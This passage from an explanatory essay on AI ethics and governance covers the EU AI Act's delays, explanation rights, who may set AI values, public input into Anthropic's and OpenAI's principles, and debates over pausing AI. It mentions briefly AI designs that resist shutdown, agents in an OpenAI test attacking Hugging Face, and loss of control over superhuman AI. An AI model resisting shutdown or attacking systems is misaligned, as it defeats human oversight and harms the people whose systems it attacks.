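| Telling people about AI and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that some older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their content |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
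| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with them. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice, the third of Mittelstadt's contrasts, had become an obstacle to enforcing the law.

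ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the Omnibus simplified some duties for smaller organisations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers these changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

A company that uses a banned practice already risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limits are €15 million or 3%. National authorities enforce most of the rules, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A person who suspects a breach can complain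 to a national authority, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

### What became of explicability

An example makes it easier to follow what happened to AI4People's fifth principle. Suppose a company's software sorts job applications and ranks one applicant so low that nobody reads her letter.

AI4People's recommendations would have helped her. They included enabling individuals to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of a decision and clearly assigning responsibility for any wrong. But in 2018 these were only proposals, which the company could ignore.

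In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted explicability as one of four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. It then set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

Explicability now corresponded mainly to two separate requirements, transparency and accountability. This made it easier to check, and a self-assessment list for developers followed in 2020. But the separation also weakened the connection between the two. For Floridi and colleagues, knowing why a decision happened was part of finding out who should answer for it. A company could now meet the transparency requirement by publishing technical documents and the accountability requirement by appointing a manager who hadn't read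 them. The requirements were still voluntary.

The AI Act calls the seven principles non-binding and mentions them in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law without imposing duties. Its binding articles divide transparency further, according to who receives the information. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the company that uses it enough information to interpret the results. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark artificial content. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a company's decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the company for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

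Article 86 names an organisation that owes a job applicant an answer, which the earlier texts did not do. But the answer is narrower than the one AI4People proposed. The employer must explain what part the software played, but not how it works, and an employer that bought the software may not know why it ranked her low. The article also covers only certain high-risk uses, so it would not help a customer whose complaint was mishandled by a shop's chatbot.

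The applicant can hardly rely on even this much in December 2026, because the rules for high-risk hiring software do not apply for another year. Article 50 does apply, so if a chatbot interviewed her, she must be able to learn that it was one. This is useful, but it answers neither of the questions that made up explicability.

For now, an older law may help her more. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions that software makes about them without real human involvement. In February 2025, in a case brought after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An employer could avoid this duty by having a recruiter genuinely review each ranking, but then a person would at least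 have to read the letter.

### Do the Act's grounds match its machinery?

According to the first recital, the Act is meant to improve the functioning of the market, promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. Loriga interprets the Act as a social contract of the kind Thomas Hobbes described, in which people accept limits on their freedom in return for security under a common power. Such a contract needs an agreement, an enforcer and a way of holding the parties to account. Loriga quotes Hobbes's remark that covenants "without the sword, are but words". The earlier lists offered at most an agreement, so on this reading the Act's main contribution is enforcement.

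Loriga finds the Act weaker on trust. Following Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Mittelstadt, he objects that it treats a system as trustworthy once experts have judged its risks acceptable, whereas real trust depends on how institutions behave over time and whether they respond to the people affected. He imagines a nurse who notices that a hospital's AI ranks elderly patients too low for intensive care. She overrides it and files a report with both the provider and an independent body that can demand corrections. Under the Act, by contrast, standards bodies that few patients have heard of set much of the practical detail.

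Loriga also criticises the Act's fixed levels of risk, because the same model can help write recipes and assess patients. General-purpose systems are on the market, which makes this objection more important, but Loriga weakens it by doubting that they are. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models answer part of the objection.

The idea of a contract also implies consent that a job applicant never gave. Hobbes's people each have a reason to agree because they are roughly equal in their power to harm each other, but an applicant cannot threaten an AI company and has never bargained with one.

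A Kantian would start instead with the principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The Act's bans fit this principle well, since a company may not manipulate people in the ways they cover, however much it would gain. The rules for high-risk systems are instead modeled on product safety, and require the provider to reduce risks to an acceptable level. A hiring system could comply fully and still reject some good applicants unfairly. A Kantian would then ask whether the company can justify its decision to the person it rejected, which makes the right to an explanation the most important of these rules. The EU has in effect delayed that right along with the rest, partly because technical standards were not ready, but an employer doesn't need such standards to tell an applicant the main reasons for rejecting her.

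## Who may decide, and on what authority, from 2020

Explaining a decision to a rejected job applicant does not show what gave the employer, or the company that trained its software, the right to set the standard she failed. The lists of AI principles mostly did not address that question. It became harder to avoid as developers got better at alignment, which means training a model to act on chosen goals and values, because it matters more who chooses them when the training works better.

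### Gabriel's search for fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that discovering the true moral theory would not solve the alignment problem, because the people who discovered it could not prove it to everyone else. He relied on what John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that thoughtful people reach different views about how to live. A developer that built one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel therefore thought the task was to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their other disagreements, and he considered three ways to find them.

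One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Muslim, a Kantian and a utilitarian can all condemn torture. Gabriel saw human rights as the best candidate, but rights against violence give an AI assistant little guidance on ordinary requests, while rights to goods such as health care give more but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, nevertheless urge Anthropic to base the ethical terms it uses on human rights law and the UN Guiding Principles. Those principles address companies directly, which answers part of Gabriel's worry, but they are not binding.

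Another route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thought that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe. He suggested more tentatively that they might also want opportunities for human control, and might require AI to benefit the worst-off.

The remaining route is to combine people's actual opinions. Simple majority voting can fail even with three voters. Suppose they rank three ways for a chatbot to treat questions about dangerous drugs:

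| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Answer fully | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Voter 2 | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Voter 3 | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with a warning |

Two of the three prefer a full answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whichever policy the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one of a few mild conditions. Gabriel still saw a role for voting, because a vote after public discussion shows that people have endorsed a principle, which no philosopher's argument can show. But he warned against tying AI too closely to what people believe today, since past societies accepted grave injustices.

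### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people online to test the thought experiment in a game where four players harvest trees with help from an AI assistant. Some players start in a rich part of the field and others in a poor one. Each participant chose whether the assistant should follow a principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who were already well placed. Participants behind the veil chose before learning their own position, while a control group knew theirs.

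| Study | Participants | Version of the game | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time with an avatar | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times as high |
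| 5 | 235 | The principles were called only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did so.

The participants then moved to new positions and chose again, knowing where they stood. In study 2, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a selfish reason to change their minds. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. This is some evidence that people keep to a choice made behind the veil after they learn their position, which matters if they are to go on living under the principle. But the effect was absent among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, and studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference in how often people kept to their choice.

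Study 5 also casts doubt on the main result, because the veil had no clear effect without the word "disadvantaged", even though participants could still see from a chart who would gain under each principle. The wording may therefore explain part of the effect in the other studies. The veil was also thin, since it hid a participant's place in a field of trees but not their religion or politics, which are what people disagree about when they argue over how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

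### When a company governs

While Gabriel asked how to choose principles fairly, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what gives anyone the right to apply them to other people. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that companies that align a model govern its users. He uses "govern" to mean settling, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of a community or institution. A developer that trains a model to refuse to give bomb-making instructions sets a norm for its users and removes their option of breaking it.

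Software can make disobedience impossible, whereas laws usually threaten a penalty for it. Meta, for example, put a four-foot boundary around each person's avatar in its virtual world Horizons to stop users from groping one another. Lazar imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. It needs no police, and its inhabitants have no duty to obey the law because they cannot disobey it. But they could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Lazar concludes that theories of authority are incomplete if they deal only with coercion and law.

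He judges power by three questions:

- **What is it for?** The ends must be justified.
- **How do people use it?** They must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, explaining decisions and allowing appeals.
- **Who holds it?** They must have a right to it, and for governing power that right must come from the community they govern, through democratic procedures.

Lazar calls the standard for how people use power "procedural legitimacy" and the right to hold power "authority". Most political philosophers would call that right "legitimacy" as well.

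Good results show only that power is being used for good ends. Suppose a company runs a service everyone depends on, and runs it well, but nobody can challenge or replace its managers. Users are less free, because they are subject to whatever the managers decide. They are not the managers' equals, because they have no power over the managers in return. And they do not govern themselves, because others set the terms on which they live together. Lazar allows that an emergency can outweigh these objections, but thinks such cases should be rare.

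His example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what users may post. Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists only because Facebook decided to create it. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024) he gives a case with higher stakes. During the Covid pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a system designed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support tracing by health workers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

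One could reply that a newspaper editor also sets rules without asking anyone, and readers who dislike them can buy another paper. Lazar accepts that how power is exercised and who exercises it matter most when the stakes are high and the power amounts to governing. The disagreement is partly about how much choice people have. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's refusals at home can try another, but an employee whose firm has chosen the model can't. Switching also achieves little if all the leading developers adopt similar rules.

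A harder problem is that democratic authority over a chatbot could become government control over what people may ask it. Lazar's procedural standard would restrain an elected government as well as a company. But no existing institution has both a mandate from all of a global model's users and firm limits on its power over them. For now, the choice is mostly between companies, which have no mandate, and governments, which have one only from their own citizens and may be more tempted than companies to censor.

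Lazar adds that the models themselves exercise power. Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles used in training, drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles were not ranked, and the model had to work out for itself what they required in each case. Lazar doubts that a machine could ever have the authority to govern, however well aligned it was, and concludes that people should prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI instead of trying to make it benevolent.

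### Power-sharing and human flourishing

Lazar's argument concerns people who already hold power, while the political philosopher Danielle Allen is more concerned with how widely a society spreads it. Many liberals give priority to liberties that protect people from interference, such as privacy. Allen's "power-sharing liberalism" gives equal protection to positive liberties, above all the right to take part in political decisions, and does not allow a society to trade them for greater wealth. Allen, Sarah Hubbard and colleagues apply this to AI in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025). They object that current approaches are reactive, punitive and protective of the status quo. They want governments to direct technology towards human flourishing, which they think requires stable democracy and economic empowerment.

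Under this theory, an arrangement could be unacceptable even if it passes a simple test of consent. Suppose that voters freely chose one company to run their schools, hospitals and courts with AI, and kept the right to appeal every decision. The company would have a mandate and proper procedures, but citizens would soon have little power of their own and might be unable to take the mandate back. The theory gives a legislature an aim for the whole economy, but it is too broad to help a developer much in deciding which requests a model should refuse.

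An older idea leads to a similar conclusion. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a 2024 white paper from a project involving Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas start from Aristotle's view that people live well by exercising their distinctively human capacities. These include reasoning, speaking and living with others in a political community. The case for democratic control of AI then runs:

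1. A good life consists largely in exercising these capacities well.
2. Deliberating with others about common affairs exercises all of them.
3. Therefore people who leave such decisions to a wise ruler, human or artificial, lose part of a good life, even if the ruler decides better than they would.

Lazar argues that unaccountable rule wrongs people because it treats them as inferiors. On the Aristotelian argument, it also makes their lives worse. This is a reason for people to keep making some decisions themselves, even if AI became both wiser than them and perfectly obedient to them.

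The second premise does not set politics apart, since running a choir or a family business also takes reason, speech and cooperation. Many people live well without any interest in politics. Rawls thought that a state should not rest on the doctrine that political life is the highest good, because citizens can reasonably reject it. Gabriel's argument from pluralism counts against building that doctrine into AI for the same reason. A more modest version avoids this objection by claiming only that people need the opportunity to take part in decisions that shape their lives, whether or not they use it.

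### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The most widely addressed statement of this concern came from the Catholic Church. In the encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) discusses AI in a chapter on technology and dominance. The encyclical is dated 15 May, the anniversary of Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical responding to the industrial revolution. Paragraphs 104 to 110 bear most directly on who should decide.

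Leo XIV draws there on subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching under which larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. A school could decide how its pupils use an AI tutor, a national parliament could decide whether courts may use AI, and only dangers that cross borders would need a global authority. Companies already apply something like this when they let users change a chatbot's tone. But under subsidiarity, leaving the strictest rules to a company also needs a justification, because a company is neither the smallest body able to set them nor a public one.

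The pope also objects to a morality for AI that is "determined by a few". This is close to Gabriel's and Lazar's complaint, but it could mean either that too few people take part, in which case a wider vote would help, or that morality is not something any number of people can determine. Catholic teaching holds that moral truth does not depend on votes, so the pope could not accept a vote to build AI that treated some people as worthless. Gabriel would also want safeguards against that vote, but his reason is that majorities make mistakes and impose their values on others, and his argument does not depend on there being a moral truth.

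Finally, Leo XIV calls on people to "disarm" AI. He also uses the verb for things other than weapons, as in May 2025, when he asked journalists to "disarm words" days after his election. His call to disarm AI appears in a chapter on dominance, which suggests that he wants people to give up using AI to overpower others, in commerce and politics as well as in war. That is a broader aim than a treaty on autonomous weapons, and compliance would be much harder to check.

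Few of these claims need religious premises. The European Union's treaties contain a principle of subsidiarity, and an atheist can object to rule by a few or to an arms race. Other parts of the encyclical depend on faith. It presents grace as the authentic way to become "more than human", in contrast to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. The universal destination of goods, the principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, traditionally rests on the belief that God gave them to all. A secular reader could reach a similar conclusion about AI from the fact that developers train models on the writing of millions of people. Human dignity can have a religious or a secular basis. In Rawls's terms, the encyclical's political claims could belong to an overlapping consensus, but its account of why they are true could not.

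### Two companies ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether members of the public could write a model's principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added 1,127 of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and demands that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes, leaving 275 statements.

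*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent that. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the score of each statement was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement needed about 0.723 to get in. Suppose that one group contains 70% of the participants and the other 30%:

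- If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, 78.5% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and the statement fails.
- If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and the statement passes.

The test is therefore much stricter than a majority vote. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group, so a small religious community could lose every time with little effect on the scores. It also removes whatever divides people, so a constitution made this way gives the least guidance on the disputes where the question of authority matters most.

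The researchers then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's own. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The models scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%) and on a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), so public input did not visibly reduce the model's abilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. When principles conflicted, the model had to choose between them, which is the power that worried Lazar.

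In 2025, OpenAI tested how well its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, matched the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants did not read the document. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

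The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and used one of its own models to determine what the Model Spec required. OpenAI acknowledges that this model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. People can also like the answers that follow from the Model Spec without accepting OpenAI's right to write it.

| | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
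|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked answers and explained their choices |
| Who set the limits | Researchers chose the first 21 statements and removed unsuitable ones | Researchers chose the prompts |
| Who turned the results into rules | Researchers, using a fixed formula and some judgement | Researchers and AI models, followed by internal review |
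| Who decided what to adopt | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Only the last row matters for authority. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar says that consulting the people affected is important but insufficient while the company keeps the final decision. Anthropic trained the public's model for research, and later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its study suggested, deferred others and rejected others. It did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they had meant.

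### Who writes the constitution and the Model Spec

Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith and other colleagues wrote or shaped parts of it. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Under the constitution, Claude trusts Anthropic more than the businesses that build on the model, and usually trusts those businesses more than their users, but it may refuse a seriously unethical request from any of them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, gives "Anthropic decides" as its short answer to the question of who decides.

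Anthropic's justification is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has superior wisdom. This is a good reason for Claude not to choose a different overseer, but it is a weaker answer to Lazar. A restaurant's responsibility for the safety of its food, for example, does not give it the right to write the hygiene code.

Under the constitution, Claude should also judge other people's attempts to gain power by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold those people to account, and whether they act openly. By these criteria, Anthropic's own writing of the constitution does well on openness but poorly on accountability, because no outsider can amend the text or require Anthropic to answer a criticism.

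Several lawyers object to the name "constitution". Critics writing in Lawfare argue that it borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product. Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by the blogger Doug Belshaw, points out that the document "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy" because it is not a social contract. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* goes further and argues that such a thorough document closes off public debate by seeming to have settled everything. This argument is less convincing, because if Anthropic had published a single page, its staff would still have made the detailed decisions and critics would have had less to dispute.

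OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits should lie, and people could not debate them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI says many changes have followed public feedback.

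The Model Spec distinguishes defaults, which users or the businesses that build on the model can change, from hard rules, which they cannot. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt the public's proposals on higher-ranking rules, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users and businesses cannot change. Safety is a reason for this, because a survey is a poor way to decide what a model may reveal about making weapons. But that reason does not obviously apply to every hard rule, and OpenAI decides which rules are hard. A later revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency, and still left it to OpenAI to set the firm boundaries.

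OpenAI has also put the text of the Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone may copy and rewrite it. This is useful to other developers but gives users little power, because rewriting a copy does not change how ChatGPT behaves. The public's most effective route to influence is still legislation, which companies have to obey.

Short of that, a company could promise to adopt any change to a default that wins a stated level of support from every major group in a survey, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. It would keep control of dangerous subjects but could no longer ignore the public without explaining why.

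### Expertise, speed and borders

Many engineers doubt that the public knows enough to help. Some statements in Anthropic's experiment support this doubt, since participants asked for things the training method could not provide. OpenAI's participants also judged each prompt in isolation. A person may reasonably like a persuasive political message tailored to them without considering what millions of such messages would do to an election. OpenAI cited this kind of danger as a reason not to simply follow participants' preferences.

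But expertise in training models does not include expertise in how much free speech to give up for safety. Citizens can also learn. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 members of the public spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing doctors, lawyers and campaigners on abortion. They recommended a much more liberal law, and in a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing comparable. In a follow-up to its study, OpenAI let participants write their own criteria for a good answer but did not show these to anyone else, so participants could not learn from or persuade each other.

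The Irish process took about eighteen months from the first weekend on abortion to the vote, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. This slowness is an obstacle to public decisions about a particular model. It matters less for principles that should outlast any one model, or for whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Urgent decisions could stay with the company until a standing panel of citizens reviews them.

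AI may also make deliberation faster. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model draft statements summarizing the opinions of small groups in Britain. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But using such a system to decide how AI should behave would give some influence back to its developer, who could shape the compromises it drafts.

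OpenAI reported in early 2024 that many of the teams it had funded to test democratic methods found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. A company that surveyed people every week could therefore wait for the answer it wanted. This is another reason to prefer fewer, longer deliberations, which give people time to form a settled view.

Borders are the most serious of these problems. The Americans in Anthropic's experiment could not authorise rules for Kenyans, and Huang and colleagues did not claim that they could. OpenAI's sample was broader, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include only about 40 Americans. Even then, someone would have to decide whether to count people equally, by country or by how much AI affects them. People in countries without a frontier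 developer share the risks of AI, like the girl in Bostrom's example, but their parliaments have little power over the companies.

Different rules for different countries would solve only part of the problem, though OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults. Gabriel points out that some societies widely support practices that oppress a minority, and that controlling a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Countries would therefore need a common minimum, probably based on human rights, with local choice above it. Governments have at least signed human rights treaties, which gives such a minimum a better claim to authority than a survey or a company's own document. But they signed long before anyone had to decide what a chatbot should refuse, so somebody would still have to interpret the treaties for AI. No international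 body yet has the power to do that for every developer.

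## The dispute over the pace of AI development, from 2023

Creating such a body would take years, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Since 2023 people have argued about whether developers should slow down so that institutions can catch up. Some want work on the most powerful AI to stop until it meets certain conditions, while others want it to proceed unless someone shows that it does harm. A third group would rather make society resilient than restrict the technology. A fourth wants to slow down at chosen points, and this position gained the most support in 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers adopted versions of it.

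### Stopping until it is safe

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories called on all developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no frontier developer paused.

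The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, set conditions instead of a fixed period, because a pause of fixed length can end before the problem is solved. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 kept both conditions. It added demands such as off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can resist shutdown or improve themselves without human direction. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, supported the declaration.

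Unlike these texts, *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) explains in detail how to enforce a stop. It is a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Aguirre would prohibit a runaway process leading to superintelligence but only manage the powerful general systems that already exist, because a prohibition needs a clear definition and existing systems involve many grey areas. The prohibition would have to be international, since a company could escape a local one by moving.

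He would enforce it through hardware. AI chips resemble enriched uranium in being scarce, expensive and hard to make, but unlike uranium they can contain security features, as many phones do. A chip could work only in an approved location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a licensed amount of computation until a regulator renewed the licence. The argument for stopping then runs:

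1. Nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and losing control of it could be permanent.
2. Competition makes it very hard for any company or country to stop alone.
3. Governments can stop together and check on one another, because training such AI takes rare hardware.
4. Therefore governments should prohibit it until scientists know how to control it and the public agrees.

Barnett and colleagues would dispute the third premise, because they think no state will forgo a decisive advantage. Aguirre answers that AGI would absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it, so there is no advantage to win. But a leader who saw even a one-in-three chance of staying in control might still race. The premise also depends on current training methods. If researchers learned to train such a system with a thousandth of the chips, regulators could miss it, and a long prohibition would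 give researchers more time to learn how.

The two conditions for lifting the ban need definitions too. A government would have to know how many dissenting scientists a consensus can include, and whether support in one country is enough when a failure would affect every country.

### Proceeding unless someone shows harm

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary principle. He considered the freedom to innovate so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it should have to justify doing so. In his view, they should judge risks by the available science rather than public alarm, count the benefits that the restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction proportionate to the likely harm. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, which requires the innovator to show that a product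 is safe.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made a similar case in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that if governments base policy on the worst cases, the best cases will never happen. The argument has two main premises. First, people underestimate the harm a restriction does, because nobody can list in advance the inventions it would prevent. Second, people can usually repair harm from a technology after it appears, through lawsuits, insurance, better products and laws aimed at a specific problem. On this view, developers should be free to proceed until someone shows that serious harm is likely.

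The premise about repair holds for most software, but it conflicts with Collingridge's observation that by the time a harm is apparent, controlling the technology has often become slow and expensive. Thierer would allow precaution for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A 5% chance of losing control of AI in ten years would fail this test however many people it might kill, because it is neither highly probable nor immediate. Thierer could reply that a looser test would let people block almost anything by imagining a disaster, which is the defect of Jonas's rule. Gardiner's requirement that a danger be realistic lies between the two, since it demands evidence but not proof that the harm is likely.

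### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that talk of superintelligence misleads both sides. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. AI methods may improve quickly, but useful applications spread only as fast as people and organisations change, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This slow spread would give society time to adapt.

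They oppose restrictions on who may have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge of how to build capable models spreads and the cost of building them falls, so restrictions must become ever more intrusive to keep working.
2. Restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards, so a single flaw can affect everyone.
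3. Developers can't train a model to refuse all misuse, because misuse depends on context. An email asking staff to open a document may be honest or part of a fraud, and the model that writes it often can't tell.
4. Therefore society should put its defences where attacks arrive, as email filters do, and help defenders to use AI as well.

This has much in common with Buterin's d/acc, but Narayanan and Kapoor reach it by denying that superintelligence is close enough to guide policy. They add that resilience is a good investment even if they are wrong. That is true of email filters and hospital back-up systems, but less true of unrestricted access, because if everyone obtained the weights of a dangerous model, no government could get them back.

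Slow adoption also gives little protection against a model that its developer uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test, not a product, so the pace at which hospitals or factories were adopting AI made no difference.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to decide for how long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) offers an explicit method for this. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

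The simplest version of his model has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If the superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when 1,400(1 − *p*) is greater than 40, or when *p* is below about 97%.

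This startling figure comes partly from leaving out the option of waiting. Suppose that a launch today carries a 20% risk and that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The model represents 40 years of life expectancy as a constant 2.5% chance of death each year. The gain and the cost of waiting, both measured as yearly rates, are at first:

- **Gain:** the risk from AI falls by about 2.1 percentage points a year. (This is slightly more than 10% of 20% because the fall is continuous and fastest at the start.)
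- **Cost:** 2.5% of people die a year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, which leaves 2.0 points. The ordinary life that people enjoy while waiting offsets a little of this, so the cost is about 1.9 points.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile, but only barely. As the risk falls, further research removes less of it, and more of the people who die while waiting would have survived the launch. After 8.1 months, the risk is about 18.6% and the benefit of waiting longer equals the harm, so it is time to launch.

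In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch depends heavily on how fast safety improves. If safety does not improve, people facing a 20% risk should launch at once, because waiting gains them nothing. If it improves by 50% a year, they should wait 2.6 years, but if it improves by 90% a year, they should wait only 1.3 years, because the danger soon becomes small.

It depends just as much on whose interests count. The first row of this table gives Bostrom's results for a 20% starting risk, and the other rows apply the same method to illustrative figures. For future generations, the loss from waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, ends humanity first. The calculation assumes that a successful launch would remove that danger.

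| Whose interests count | Yearly risk while waiting | Wait if safety improves 10% a year | Wait if 50% | Wait if 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average person alive now | 2.5% chance of death | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| A person of about 80 | 5% chance of death | None | 1.6 years | 1 year |
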